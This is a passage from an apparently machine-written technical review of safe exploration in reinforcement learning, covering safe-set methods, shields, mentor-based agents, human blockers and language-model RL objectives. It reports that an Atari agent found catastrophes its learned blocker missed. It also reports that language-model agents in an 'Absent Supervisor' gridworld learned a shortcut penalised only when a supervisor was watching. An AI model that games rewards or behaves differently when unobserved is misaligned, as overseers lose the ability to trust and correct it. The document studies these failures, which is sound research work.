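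In a simulated test, the agent had to keep a pendulum upright with a weak motor. It started with a model that had the wrong mass and no friction. After 50 measurements, it had a much larger region of attraction and a better policy, and the pendulum had never fallen. As in the rover test, the experimenters replaced the theorem's error margin with a fixed one, here two standard deviations. The algorithm also checks the region on a grid, which limits it to small systems. With 100 points per dimension, a pendulum needs 10,000 checks, and a machine with six state variables needs a trillion. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) add in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* that the method relies on manually resetting the system at every time step.

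Predictive control does not use a grid. At each step, the controller plans a short way ahead, allowing for model errors, and accepts only plans that end in a small region where a backup policy can keep the system safe indefinitely. It takes the first action and plans again. If it finds no acceptable new plan, it follows the rest of the old one into the safe region. The designer has to know that region and a bound on the model errors. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) object in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* that solving an optimisation problem at every step takes a lot of computation.

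### Falling back on a cautious policy

Two algorithms from 2026 scale better because they certify whole policies instead of building an explicit set of safe states. But their guarantees are weaker, since they only keep the expected cost of each training episode within a budget.

Wendl and colleagues start with a cautious policy from a simulator or from old data. Before each action, their algorithm, SOOPER, adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of what the episode would still cost if the cautious policy took over right after that action. If the total exceeds the budget, the cautious policy takes over immediately. With a budget of 10 and a cost so far of 6, for example, an estimate of 4.5 would trigger the handover. The agent plans in a learned simulation where the episode ends at the handover, with a final reward equal to a low estimate of what the cautious policy would still earn.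 It therefore learns to avoid handing over when it can safely earn more by continuing.

The guarantee holds with probability at least 1 − δ. It requires smooth dynamics with known constants, normally distributed noise, error bounds that contain the true dynamics, and a cautious policy that meets the budget in every initially plausible environment. Under these assumptions, regret grows slowly enough that its average approaches zero. But the theorem adds a large penalty for model uncertainty to the estimated cost. With four state variables, a discount factor of 0.99, noise of 0.1, a maximum cost of 1 and an error margin of two standard deviations, the penalty is about 5,900 times the uncertainty. An uncertainty of 0.005 in a single step would therefore exceed a budget of 25.

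The evidence that SOOPER is useful therefore comes from its experiments, which used an ensemble of neural networks to estimate uncertainty. In five simulated tasks, the physics differed from the physics the cautious policy had trained on. SOOPER stayed within the budget throughout training in all five, and performed at least as well as any competing method that did the same. The competing methods included Wagener and colleagues' earlier intervention method. Wendl and colleagues then trained a real remote-controlled race car to reach a goal behind three tyres. Over five seeds, SOOPER earned roughly twice the reward of the cautious policy and kept the measured cost within the limit.

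SBSRL, an algorithm by Vignola and colleagues, draws several plausible models of the environment and accepts a policy only if it stays within a slightly reduced budget in every one. It also requires each policy to visit enough poorly understood states. This requirement has no effect if the policy with the highest predicted reward already meets it. If no safe policy can meet it, exploration ends because little remains to be learned.

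SBSRL makes assumptions similar to SOOPER's, including that the initial policy is safe in every plausible environment. With probability at least 1 − 2δ, every policy it runs meets the budget, and after finitely many episodes it finds a policy that is nearly optimal among those it can reach through gradual safe changes. The proof requires at least one sampled model to be close to the truth everywhere, and the number of models needed for this grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With illustrative constants, it is about 66,000 for four variables and about 10⁴⁹ for 45. Vignola and colleagues acknowledge that the bound can be large and report that far fewer models are enough in practice.

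In two simulated pendulum swing-up tasks, SBSRL stayed within its limit in every episode over five seeds. A version that checked only the average model broke the limit in both tasks. The hardware test again used a race car and tyres, this time with three seeds. The agent took 45 numbers as input and started from recordings of real drives, and cost was the kinetic energy lost in collisions. SBSRL improved on its initial policy and stayed within the limit, while a version that relied on the average cost prediction had higher costs during training. Both race-car experiments show that learning on real hardware under a cost limit is possible, but with three and five seeds they provide little evidence about rare failures. Both algorithms also assume that someone can reset the machine after each episode.

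### A cheaper safe set

Murali and colleagues (September 2026) return to the stricter goal of keeping every visited state safe, and aim to do so with less computing time. Doubling the number of measurements multiplies the work of a Gaussian process by about eight, which is a problem for a rover with a small processor. Their algorithm, CoLSafe-MDP, estimates the safety of each cell on a map by averaging the measurements made within a radius λ. A new measurement changes only a few running totals, so an update takes the same time regardless of how many measurements came before.

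The algorithm assumes a safe start, noise of limited size, a known L, and exact knowledge of where each action leads. Its error bound is L × λ plus a noise term that shrinks with more data. With the settings of the grid experiment (L = 0.08, λ = 1, noise of 0.04, δ = 0.05 and 400 cells), the bound is 0.33 after one nearby measurement, 0.14 after ten and 0.10 after a hundred, and it never falls below 0.08. Certifying the next cell requires a further margin of 0.08, so the algorithm can never certify a cell from a neighbour whose estimated safety is less than 0.16 above the threshold. On the Mars map, where the limit is a slope of 29 degrees, the rover must find a slope below about 21.5 degrees before it can certify the next cell.

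On that map, exploration took 0.79 seconds of computing and led to no violations, while a method based on Gaussian processes took 10.73 seconds and led to one. The paper also reports 1,979 certified safe states, against 674 for the Gaussian-process method. But the map has only 1,600 cells, a sixth of them unsafe, so 1,979 cannot be a count of different safe cells. The Gaussian-process method also used a rule that stops its exploration early. The gain in speed is convincing, but the claim of wider exploration needs checking. Murali and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs more iterations than its rivals to expand the safe set.

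### Filters that correct actions

A designer who already knows what makes an action dangerous can leave the learning algorithm unchanged and check its actions before they take effect. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh and colleagues (2018) build such a check, called a shield, from a formal safety rule and a simplified model of the environment. They treat the environment as an opponent. Starting with the states that break the rule, they repeatedly add every state from which the opponent can force a violation whatever the agent does, until there are none left to add. The shield then blocks any action that could lead to one of these states.

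Suppose the robot must never run out of charge, and each block uses one or two units. Three blocks from its charger, it needs six units to be sure of getting back. If it has eight, driving one block further away could leave it with six units when it needs eight, so the shield prevents that move. With ten units, the shield would allow it. The shield doesn't need probabilities or knowledge of the reward, but it needs the limit of two units per block. If a cold day raises consumption to three, the shield will allow a trip that leaves the robot stranded.

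Control barrier functions do a similar job for continuous motion. The designer chooses a function that is positive in safe states and zero at the boundary, and a filter limits how fast its value can fall. For example, the function could be a robot's distance to a wall, and the filter could let the robot cover at most a quarter of that distance per step. At 2 metres from the wall, the filter reduces a proposed move of 0.8 metres to 0.5. The limit falls to 0.375 metres on the next step and keeps shrinking, so the robot never reaches the wall. This requires a good model of how the robot responds to commands. If the wheels slip an extra 0.1 metres towards the wall on every step, the robot hits it on the seventh.

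Yang and colleagues report that hand-designed filters are usually too restrictive, because designers leave wide margins to ensure safety. Because a filter stops dangerous actions from taking effect, it can also hide that the agent still prefers them, and the danger returns if someone removes the filter. *CBF-RL* (2025) addresses this by filtering actions during training and also rewarding the agent for choosing safe ones itself. The resulting policy let a humanoid robot avoid obstacles and climb stairs without a filter. The training took place in simulation, so this is evidence about the safety of the final policy, not about safe exploration on a real robot.

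### How a false assumption would show

All these guarantees are conditional, and an operator can watch for signs that a condition has failed.

| Assumption | Result if it is false | Sign in the records |
|---|---|---|
| The start or the backup policy is safe | The agent has nowhere safe to retreat to | Harm in the first episodes, or after the backup takes over |
| The safety value changes by at most L per metre | The agent certifies unsafe states | Nearby measurements that differ by more than L allows |
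| The error bounds contain the truth | The safe set grows too fast | New measurements outside their predicted range |
| The model of the agent's own movements is right | A safe plan ends in an unsafe place | The agent arrives in states that the model had excluded |
| The safety signal measures the harm that matters | The agent does damage that it never registers | None |

The smoothness assumption is easy to test where the agent has been. If the robot measures a spare grip of 3.0 at one point and 1.6 a metre further on, each with an error of at most 0.1, spare grip changed by at least 1.2 in that metre. An L of 1 is therefore too low, and exploration should stop. The test cannot detect a sudden drop that the robot has not yet reached, so where a pothole or a patch of ice is possible, L has to come from knowledge of the terrain.

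An operator can test the error bounds by applying the earlier check for overconfidence only to newly certified states, because an average that includes familiar states can hide frequent errors at the edge of the certified set. The operator also needs to test the backup policy before learning starts, including from the difficult states where an exploring agent is likely to hand over control.

If a safety signal is badly chosen, the algorithm's records will not show the harm that the signal misses. A robot that measures only its grip can drive through a flower bed or over someone's foot without logging a violation. The operator can discover such harm only from a source the algorithm does not use, such as an inspection of the route or complaints from people who live along it.

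## What no learner can guarantee alone

The guarantees so far all depend on something a designer supplied, such as a safe starting policy, a limit on how quickly danger can rise, or a reset after every episode. A better algorithm cannot remove the need for all such help. Without it, an agent may be unable to tell a harmless action from a fatal one, and it can show that a crash rate is low only by risking crashes.

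### Two cities that look the same

Suppose the delivery robot passes an unmarked tunnel on every trip. In one city, the tunnel is a shortcut that raises the reward of that trip and all later ones from 1 to 2. In another, it ends in a flooded shaft, and a robot that enters earns 0 from then on. Until it enters, the robot observes the same things in both cities, so it must behave the same way in both.

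Suppose the robot has T trips to make and enters the tunnel after τ of them. In the first city, it loses 1 on each of the τ trips before it enters. In the second, it loses 1 on each of the remaining T − τ. The two losses add up to T whatever τ is, even if the robot chooses τ at random or never enters. So in at least one of the cities the expected loss is T/2 or more, an average of at least 1/2 per trip however many trips the robot makes.

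*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) calls this the "Heaven or Hell" problem. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019) points out that, because of such traps, no algorithm can guarantee that regret grows more slowly than T, even when the list of possible environments is finite. Most regret theorems avoid the problem by assuming ergodicity or a reset after each episode. With a reset, a robot that enters the flooded shaft loses only one trip. The robot can also use prior beliefs to decide. If it thinks a shaft is very unlikely to be flooded, entering maximises its expected reward but doesn't guarantee its safety.

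Letting the agent refuse to act only partly helps. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2025) study an agent that can either abstain, for a reward of 0, or follow an existing policy. The policy works in familiar situations, and its reward changes by at most L per unit of distance from them. If the agent faces T situations, all at distance T, the policy's reward could be 1 in every one or as low as 1 − LT. An agent that ever acts risks the low reward, and one that never acts could miss a total reward of T. With L = 1 and T = 1,000, any agent's regret averaged over the two cases is at least 499.5. Liaw and Plaut also give a cautious algorithm whose average regret goes to zero when situations come from a fixed distribution. But it learns by acting close to what it knows, so it doesn't help a robot about to enter an unfamiliar tunnel.

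### What thorough exploration leads to

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves a much more general result, using two standards of performance from *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011). An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment that a computer program could simulate, its expected future reward converges to the best possible from its current position. The weak version requires only that the shortfall, averaged over time, goes to zero.

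Both standards ignore past mistakes. A robot at the bottom of the shaft counts as optimal, because no policy could do better from there. Low regret is much harder to achieve, since it compares the robot with one that stayed out of the tunnel.

The theorem says that for a strongly asymptotically optimal agent, any given event either happens or becomes inaccessible, with probability 1. Inaccessible means that, after some time, the agent has no more recognisable opportunities to cause the event with at least some fixed probability. If the event is the agent's destruction, Cohen and colleagues call an agent that can no longer cause it incapacitated. They assume that nothing the agent can do in the true environment leads to nearly maximal reward forever. The proof has five steps:

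1. Suppose the agent keeps returning to some recognisable situation but tries a certain action there only seven times in its whole existence.
2. Imagine a second environment that is identical to the true one until the eighth try and gives maximal reward forever afterwards. A program could simulate this environment too, so the agent has to perform well in it.
3. The agent never makes the eighth try, so it behaves the same way in both environments. In the second one, it repeatedly passes up an action that would bring maximal reward, and its shortfall never disappears. This contradicts the assumption that it is asymptotically optimal.
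4. The agent must therefore try every action infinitely often in any situation that keeps recurring. Extending the argument one action at a time gives the same result for plans of any length.
5. If one of those plans destroys the agent with probability at least ε each time, its chance of surviving n tries is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ε = 0.001, that is 0.37 after 1,000 tries and 0.00005 after 10,000.

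A nearly identical proof covers weakly optimal agents, for situations that recur often enough.

The result has no time bound, so an agent could meet the standard and still survive any finite period of use. Incapacity can also be harmless, since the robot would count as incapacitated if its owner permanently fenced off every danger. The proof requires an agent that treats every computable environment as possible, so its second step fails if the designer rules out in advance that a tunnel could lead to endless reward.

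The theorem also doesn't cover an agent that maximises expected reward under its prior beliefs, because such an agent may stop exploring. In an example from the paper, one action always gives a reward of 0.5. Another gives 0 until some unknown time and 1 from then on, but the agent assigns a probability of one half to that time never coming. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the second action once at the start is worth 0.5875, so the agent explores. If it tries again at step 100 and gets nothing, a further try is worth at most 0.455, so it stops trying that action.

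In a comment on *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen's online post about the paper, Wei Dai asked why the lesson was not simply to prefer this kind of agent. The reply was that a mentor could help such an agent too. Wei Dai's objection seems right, in that the theorem counts against a standard of performance, not against learning itself. But an agent that relies on its prior is only as safe as that prior, which can steer it into traps as well as away from them (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026, *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*). Cohen's advice in the post was "exploration isn't safe. Don't do it", and to have a trusted person explore instead.

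### How many clean trials are enough

Even when a crash is not the end of the robot, ruling one out takes many trials. If the crash rate is p and trips are independent, the chance of n trips without a crash is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below p, the operator needs so many clean trips that a route with rate p would produce such a record at most 5 per cent of the time:

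(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ log(0.05) / log(1 − p).

For p = 0.05, this gives 58.4, which rounds up to the 59 trips mentioned at the start. The requirement rises to 299 trips for p = 0.01 and 2,995 for p = 0.001. When p is small, log(1 − p) is close to −p, so the answer is about 3/p. One crash during the test raises the requirement from 59 trips to 93 for p = 0.05, and from 299 to 473 for p = 0.01.

A stricter limit does not make the test safer for a route that only just fails to meet it. A route with crash rate p would crash about three times on average in 3/p trips, whatever p is, and even if the operator stops at the first crash, there is a 95 per cent chance of having one. Routes that meet the limit often fail the test too. A route that crashes once in 200 trips on average has half the crash rate that a 1 per cent limit allows, but it has only a 22 per cent chance of completing 299 trips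 without a crash.

The count applies to one fixed policy under one set of conditions. When the agent updates its policy, the old trips are no longer direct evidence about its safety, and an agent that learns after every trip never completes the test. Testing many candidates also weakens the evidence from a pass. If an operator tests ten policies that all crash on 5 per cent of trips, there is a 39 per cent chance that at least one passes the 59-trip test.

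An agent can do better than this only with information from elsewhere. For example, if spare grip falls gradually before a slide, the robot can measure the danger without sliding. An accurate simulator can supply the trials, and someone who knows the city can tell the robot what is in the tunnel.

### A pessimistic agent with a mentor

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, show how far such a person can help in principle. Their agent assigns a probability to each model in a very long list of world models. At each step, it takes the most probable models until their probabilities add up to β, then chooses the plan with the best worst-case reward across them. The agent lets a mentor, who may be a person or a trusted policy, act in its place when the mentor would do much better under a model drawn at random from the agent's beliefs, or when every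 plan has a worst-case reward of zero.

The safety proof reverses the trick with endless reward. For any event that has not yet happened, it uses a hypothetical copy of the true environment that gives zero reward forever once the event occurs. Until then, the copy fits the data exactly as well as the true environment does, so the agent cannot rule it out. If β is close enough to 1, the copy is among the models the agent considers, and any action that would cause the event has a worst-case value of zero. The agent then does something else or hands over to the mentor.

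The probability that the agent itself ever causes the event for the first time is at most (1 − β) divided by the prior probability of the copy. If that prior is one in a million, β must be 0.99999995 to keep the bound at 5 per cent. The bound applies to any event that a program can recognise within set limits on time and memory, even one the designers have not described or thought of. In the long run, the agent's expected reward at least matches the mentor's, and the probability of a handover goes to zero.

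Cohen and Hutter's theorem gives no bound on how soon this happens, and their agent needs far too much computation to build. Ebtekar and Cohen simplify the design and add rates. Their agent treats rewards as low as −L as possible, although real rewards lie between 0 and 1. After a long run of good rewards, it therefore estimates that trying anything new could gain it little and lose it a great deal. It defers to a mentor whenever it expects a value of −1 or less, and also at random times so that it can learn from what the mentor does.

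The number of steps on which the learner does appreciably worse than its best mentor grows roughly as T^(2/3). But with a discount factor of 0.99, the random handovers in the published schedule put a mentor in control about 70 per cent of the time around the millionth step, and 26 per cent around the billionth. Safety handovers add to this. Their expected number has a fixed limit, but that limit is proportional to L, which has to double for each extra bit in the shortest program that recognises the disaster. An extra 20 bits multiplies the limit by about a million. The true number may be much smaller, but the theory gives no reason to expect that a few handovers will protect against disasters that are complicated to describe.

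Both designs also avoid good surprises. A robot would treat a new bridge as a possible catastrophe until a mentor crossed it. Ebtekar and Cohen add that their agent, which is uncomputable, might build a successor that lacks its restraint.

### Asking for help in unfamiliar states

An agent with less computing power needs a simpler way to decide when to ask for help. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) assumes that knowledge carries over between similar states. If the agent copies what its mentor did in another state, rather than doing what the mentor would do in the current one, its chance of avoiding catastrophe falls by at most a constant L times the distance between the two states. For example, a robot that saw its mentor slow to walking pace on a 10-degree slope can do the same at 11 degrees with little added risk.

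Being able to ask a mentor for help is still not enough in general. If an agent's requests become rare as its task gets longer, its worst-case chance of catastrophe provably approaches 1, even if the mentor never fails. Suppose a road has 10,000 sections, and in each one either the left or the right lane is safe, independently of the others. A robot that asks 1,000 times has to guess in at least nine sections out of ten. With L = 1 and a road 1 unit long, each step in the wrong lane adds an average risk of only 0.000025. But over a million steps, the robot would survive about one attempt in 80,000.

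The agent can succeed if the mentor's policy comes from a known class that a standard algorithm could learn in a setting without danger. This rules out mentors whose choices follow no learnable pattern. The method combines such an algorithm with a check for unfamiliar states:

1. The standard algorithm proposes an action.
2. The agent finds the nearest state in which it asked for help and the mentor chose that same action.
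3. If that state is more than a set distance ε away, the agent asks the mentor and copies the answer. Otherwise it takes the proposed action.
4. It also asks at random from time to time, so that the algorithm keeps learning.

The standard algorithm limits how many mistakes the agent makes, and the distance check limits the harm from each. In the 2025 paper, for states described by n numbers, the added risk of catastrophe over a run of T steps is at most on the order of L × T^(−1/(2n+2)), with about T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) requests. With n = 1, L = 1 and a million steps, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the agent asks about 32,000 times and makes about 32 mistakes. If ε = 0.001, each mistake adds at most 0.001 to the risk, for a total of about 0.03. Longer runs have a lower total risk because the agent sets a smaller ε.

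But with n = 10, the agent asks on more than half of the million steps, and the bound on added risk is 0.53. Real robots and software agents need far more than ten numbers to describe their situation.

The 2025 paper also extends the result to reward, showing that the agent's average reward approaches the mentor's in tasks where mistakes can be permanent and nobody resets the agent. Plaut and colleagues say that the algorithm is not ready for practical use, partly because it needs a perfect measure of distance between states. This is a serious obstacle, because the ensembles that were more certain about breast scans than about blood cells would not have triggered a request for help.

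The guarantee is relative to the mentor, so if the mentor takes the risky route and crashes on one trip in twenty, the robot may learn to do the same.

### People who block actions

In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tested human help for neural-network agents on three Atari games. A person watched each frame, replaced any catastrophic action with a safe one and gave the agent a penalty. After about four and a half hours, a second network trained on the person's decisions took over. The researchers chose which outcomes counted as catastrophes, such as moving the paddle too close to the bottom of the screen in Pong.

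Agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game without oversight, but with it they caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. In Road Runner, where the catastrophe was losing a life on the first level, oversight cut the rate from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame. An earlier version of the Road Runner blocker seemed to work until, after 16 million frames, the agent found a way to die in a corner of the screen. The blocker did not recognise this kind of death, which let the agent repeat an easy level and score more. Exploring for reward can therefore lead an agent to catastrophes that its overseer fails to detect.

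Agents that lost points for catastrophes but were not blocked from causing them never stopped causing them. In Pong, the researchers traced this to forgetting, since a network that rarely encounters a danger gradually loses what it learned about it.

They estimated the labour by multiplying three numbers: the seconds a person needs per frame, the number of frames per attempted catastrophe, and the number of catastrophes the blocker has to see. For Pong, this came to 0.8 × 166 × 120 seconds, or a little over four hours. If the agent had already learned to avoid the danger, it would attempt a catastrophe about once in 100,000 frames, and collecting the same 120 examples would take 110 days. For Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms to discover, they estimated at least a year.

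The zero-failure calculation suggests that even this is too little. If a blocker caught all of 120 new attempts, that would rule out only miss rates above 2.5 per cent. Ruling out miss rates above one in 1,000 would take 2,995 attempts without a miss. If the agent adapts to the blocker, those attempts soon stop being representative of what it does.

Blocking also requires the person to recognise danger as it arises. A mentor in the sense of Cohen and colleagues only has to act safely, which is easier when the dangerous plans are too strange for a person to follow or recognise. *UniIntervene++* (2026) tries to reduce the human labour by having a second learning agent decide when to step in, what to do and when to return control, with a person as backup.

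### What each guarantee assumes

Each kind of guarantee relies on a different assumption to avoid the tunnel problem. Liaw and Plaut point out that methods with a known safe policy generally also need a limit on how bad a single violation can be. Without that limit, any chance of trying something untested is too large.

| Guarantee | What it promises | What it must assume | Harm it still allows |
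|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded regret | The average shortfall against the best policy goes to zero | Limited losses, and resets or a way back from every mistake | Crashes while learning, and afterwards if the best policy crashes |
| Average budget | Expected cost stays within the budget, or the total excess grows slowly | A cost signal that captures the harm, limited costs, and resets; for no excess at all, also a known policy with a margin | Every crash that the budget covers, including rare disasters |
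| No worse than the old policy | With high probability, the new policy's mean return is at least the old one's, or only slightly lower | Enough data on the actions that change, and an environment that stays the same | Whatever the old policy did, and rare disasters that the mean hides |
| No violation with high probability | Every state the agent visits is safe, with probability at least 1 − δ | A safe start, danger that rises gradually at a known maximum rate, valid error bounds, and a way back | Harm that the safety signal misses, and any violation in the remaining δ |
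| Safety with a mentor | The agent's risk approaches the mentor's, and requests become rarer | A safe mentor who answers in time, and either a learnable policy with knowledge that carries over between similar states or a prior that includes the truth | Whatever the mentor would do |

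## Exploration when the learner is a language model

Most of the methods so far limit how much an agent explores, but the usual complaint about language models is that they explore too little. A language model has already learned from a huge amount of text, so its policy is sharply peaked before reinforcement learning begins, and it keeps producing variations on the same few solutions.

*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes text generation as a Markov decision process. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or part of one), and an episode is one complete answer. The reward usually comes at the end, for example 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. All the randomness comes from the model's choice of tokens, because the environment only adds each token to the end of the text. The model explores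 by sampling several answers to the same prompt.

If the reward for each answer is fixed, the best policy under the mean, CVaR or entropic risk at any β is to give the highest-scoring answer every time. The risk measure then affects only how the model learns, not which policy is best. When the model acts in an environment that responds unpredictably, the risk measure can also affect which policy is best.

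### Why sampling finds so little

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is one of the two dominant training methods. It samples a group of answers to a prompt and gives each an advantage equal to its reward minus the group's average reward. (The original version also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, omitted here because it introduces bias.) Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If every answer in the group is wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. A model with a 1 per cent chance of solving a problem produces at least one correct answer in only about 15 per cent of groups of 16.

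Researchers measure the resulting lack of variety with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. A model that always solves half its problems and never the rest scores 50 per cent at every k, while one that solves each problem 30 per cent of the time scores 30 per cent at k = 1 but above 99.9 per cent at k = 32. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models*, found that GRPO improved pass@1 but left several models with a lower pass@k than before training when k exceeded 256.

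### Rewarding rare successes

Their remedy, RS-GRPO, maximises the entropic objective with a positive β instead of the mean. The gradient of (1/β) log E[exp(βr)], where r is the reward, weights each answer by exp(βr) / (β E[exp(βr)]). Subtracting 1/β from every weight leaves the average gradient unchanged, because the probabilities of all answers must still add up to 1. This gives the advantage

A = (1/β) × (exp(βr) / E[exp(βr)] − 1),

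and the algorithm estimates the expectation from the group. As β approaches 0, A approaches the reward minus its mean, so GRPO is a special case. The rest of the training code can stay as it is.

In a group of 16 answers with β = 2, exp(βr) is 7.39 for a correct answer and 1 for a wrong one. If only one answer is correct, the average of exp(βr) is (7.39 + 15)/16 = 1.40, and the correct answer gets a weight of (7.39/1.40 − 1)/2 = 2.14, more than twice the 1 − 1/16 = 0.94 it would get under GRPO. If only one answer is wrong, the average is 6.99 and the wrong answer gets a weight of (1/6.99 − 1)/2 = −0.43, less than half the size of the −0.94 it would get under GRPO.

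The change also gives harder problems more weight in training. The total size of the weights for a prompt is greatest when the model succeeds on a fraction 1/(1 + e^(β/2)) of its attempts, which is 50 per cent for GRPO and 27 per cent at β = 2. But if no answer in the group is correct, the weights are still all zero, so RS-GRPO reinforces a rare success more strongly but does not make the first success more likely.

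GRPO can even make the best action less likely. Suppose the best action has reward 1 and probability 0.01, a decent one has reward 0.6 and probability 0.8, and a third has reward 0 and probability 0.19. The decent action's reward is above the average of 0.49, and the policy takes it 80 times as often as the best one. One ordinary gradient step with a step size of 1 therefore raises the decent action's probability so much that the best action's falls from 0.0100 to 0.0095. With β = 8, the same step raises the best action's probability to 0.0104.

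Jiang and colleagues tested this on a bandit with 100 actions. The best action had a reward of 1, but the policy started sharply peaked around another action with a reward of 0.6. Policies with β below 4 stayed at 0.6, while those with β of 4 or more found the best action.

They also proved that beyond some threshold, raising β further makes each step towards the best action smaller. A similar effect appears in the group of 16, where the single correct answer's weight rises from 2.14 at β = 2 to 2.89 at β = 4, then falls to 1.87 at β = 8 and 0.94 at β = 16, which is the same as its weight under GRPO. The weight eventually falls because the formula divides by β, while the ratio of exponentials can't exceed 16.

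The main experiments used five models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and six sets of problems from mathematics competitions. RS-GRPO improved pass@32 over GRPO by about 4 percentage points on average. It improved pass@1 by about 2 points on three of the models and roughly matched GRPO on the other two. For a 7-billion-parameter model trained on one data set, pass@1 rose from 26.6 to 28.6 per cent and pass@32 from 45.3 to 48.3. A competing method that directly targets pass@k reached 51.0 on pass@32 in the same setting, but only 26.2 on pass@1. The averages are reported without a spread across seeds, so the smaller gains are somewhat uncertain. Two of the five models did no better at high k than before training.

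The best compromise was β = 2. With higher values, the model solved more of the training problems at least once, but its average reward rose more slowly. In an analysis of individual problems, 8 per cent went from never solved under GRPO to sometimes solved under RS-GRPO, and 3 per cent went the other way. The lighter penalty also had a drawback, since 3 per cent of problems went from always solved to usually solved and only 1 per cent went the other way.

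### The best of several tries

In *Emergence of Exploration in Policy gradient reinforcement learning via Retrying*, Nishimori, Parmas and colleagues (2026) observe that exploration is pointless for an agent that will never get another try. Their objective, ReMax, scores a policy by the expected value of the best of M actions drawn from it, averaged over the agent's beliefs about the actions' values. They first proposed ReMax in a 2022 preprint, before the work on pass@k for language models.

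Suppose a delivery robot faces two new roads, one leading to a customer and the other to a dead end, and is 75 per cent sure that the customer is on the left road. With one try, it should always go left. With two tries, both drawn from the same policy, the best policy goes left 75 per cent of the time, which raises the chance that at least one try reaches the customer from 0.75 to 0.81. With three tries, the best policy goes left 63 per cent of the time. The robot explores without any bonus for unfamiliar roads. If it learns which road leads to the customer, the best policy takes that road every time, however many tries it has.

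ReMax and RS-GRPO treat chance differently. ReMax compares expected returns, so a known crash rate counts in full, and a risky action gains appeal only from the agent's uncertainty about the action's expected return. If the robot knew that the risky route crashed on one trip in ten, the route would have a mean return of 0.7 and ReMax would choose the safe one. RS-GRPO's entropic objective at β = +0.1 would value the risky route at 2.06 and choose it. This objective gives a high reward the same weight whether the agent could learn to repeat it or got it by luck.

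In bandits with ten actions, ReMax had about as much regret over 1,000 rounds as posterior sampling and upper confidence bounds. Nishimori and colleagues then built it into PPO, a dominant reinforcement learning method, and tested it on MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games, and Craftax, an open-ended survival game. It beat PPO with a bonus for randomness on MinAtar and was competitive with a tuned version of that method on Craftax. The best settings on MinAtar were mild, equivalent to 1.2 to 1.4 tries. These experiments estimated the agent's ignorance only indirectly, from fluctuations in its value estimates during training. They also relied on comparing the values of all available actions, which is impractical for a language model, so the results are weak evidence of how ReMax would work there.

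### When a failure does damage

Penalizing failure less is harmless when a model gets a sum wrong, because that wastes only computing time, but it may be harmful when the model runs commands or sends messages, since one sampled attempt could delete a customer's files.

Raising the penalty would not solve this. The exponential in the RS-GRPO formula can't fall below zero, so no outcome can have an advantage below −1/β, which is −0.5 at β = 2. Suppose 15 attempts succeed with a reward of 1 and the sixteenth does damage that the designer scores at −10. That attempt gets an advantage of −10.3 under GRPO but only −0.50 under RS-GRPO, close to the −0.43 that a harmless failure with a reward of 0 would get in its place.

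ReMax has a similar weakness. Suppose one action is always worth 2, and another is worth 10 with probability 0.1 and −20 otherwise. The second action has an expected value of −17, but the best policy for two tries still takes it about 4 per cent of the time, because only the better result counts towards the score, even though a real agent would experience both.

These conclusions are inferred from the formulas, not from experiments. Jiang and colleagues tested only mathematics problems, and the closest parallel in their results is the 3 per cent of problems that went from always solved to usually solved.

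Risk-averse fine-tuning instead trains a language model to maximise CVaR, to reduce the worst outputs, such as abusive or dangerous answers. The policy gradient described earlier gives weight only to answers in the worst fraction α, in proportion to how far each falls below the α-quantile. The table compares the weights for α = 0.25, where the worst four of 16 answers count.

| One answer in a group of 16 | Mean (GRPO) | Entropic, β = 2 | CVaR, α = 0.25 |
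|---|---|---|---|
| The only correct answer (the rest score 0) | 0.94 | 2.14 | 0 |
| The only wrong answer (the rest score 1) | −0.94 | −0.43 | −4 |
| The only damaging action, scored −10 (the rest score 1) | −10.3 | −0.50 | −44 |

CVaR penalizes the damaging action most, but it gives no weight to the only correct answer. This blindness to success kept cautious agents from finding the long path in the guarded maze, and it does the most harm to a model that already explores too little. CVaR also works only if bad outputs appear in the training samples. If one in 10,000 answers is bad, only about one in 600 groups of 16 will contain a bad answer, so the operator has to look for prompts that provoke them.

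It seems more sensible to use a risk-seeking objective for correctness and a separate cost and budget for damage. The floor of −1/β then applies only to wrong answers. Training still has to limit the damage while the model learns, because a cost signal records damage only after it happens.

### Back to the gridworlds

In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) converted the 2017 AI Safety Gridworlds to text. They used GRPO to train models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on four of these environments. In two of the four, the agent receives an observed reward, while a hidden reward records whether it did what the designer wanted.

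In the Absent Supervisor environment, the agent can take a shortcut across a tile where it is punished only if a supervisor is present. The hidden reward includes the penalty whether or not the supervisor is there. The smaller models soon settled on the shortcut, with hidden rewards near zero. At 7 billion parameters, two of three runs reached an observed reward of about 25 and a hidden reward of about 10. At 14 billion, the observed and hidden rewards were about 40 and 25, although those runs stopped before training converged. Çağatan and Zhao report that the models never discovered the safe path around the tile. They attribute this to too little exploration, because the models were competent enough to find a rewarding strategy at once and then stuck to it.

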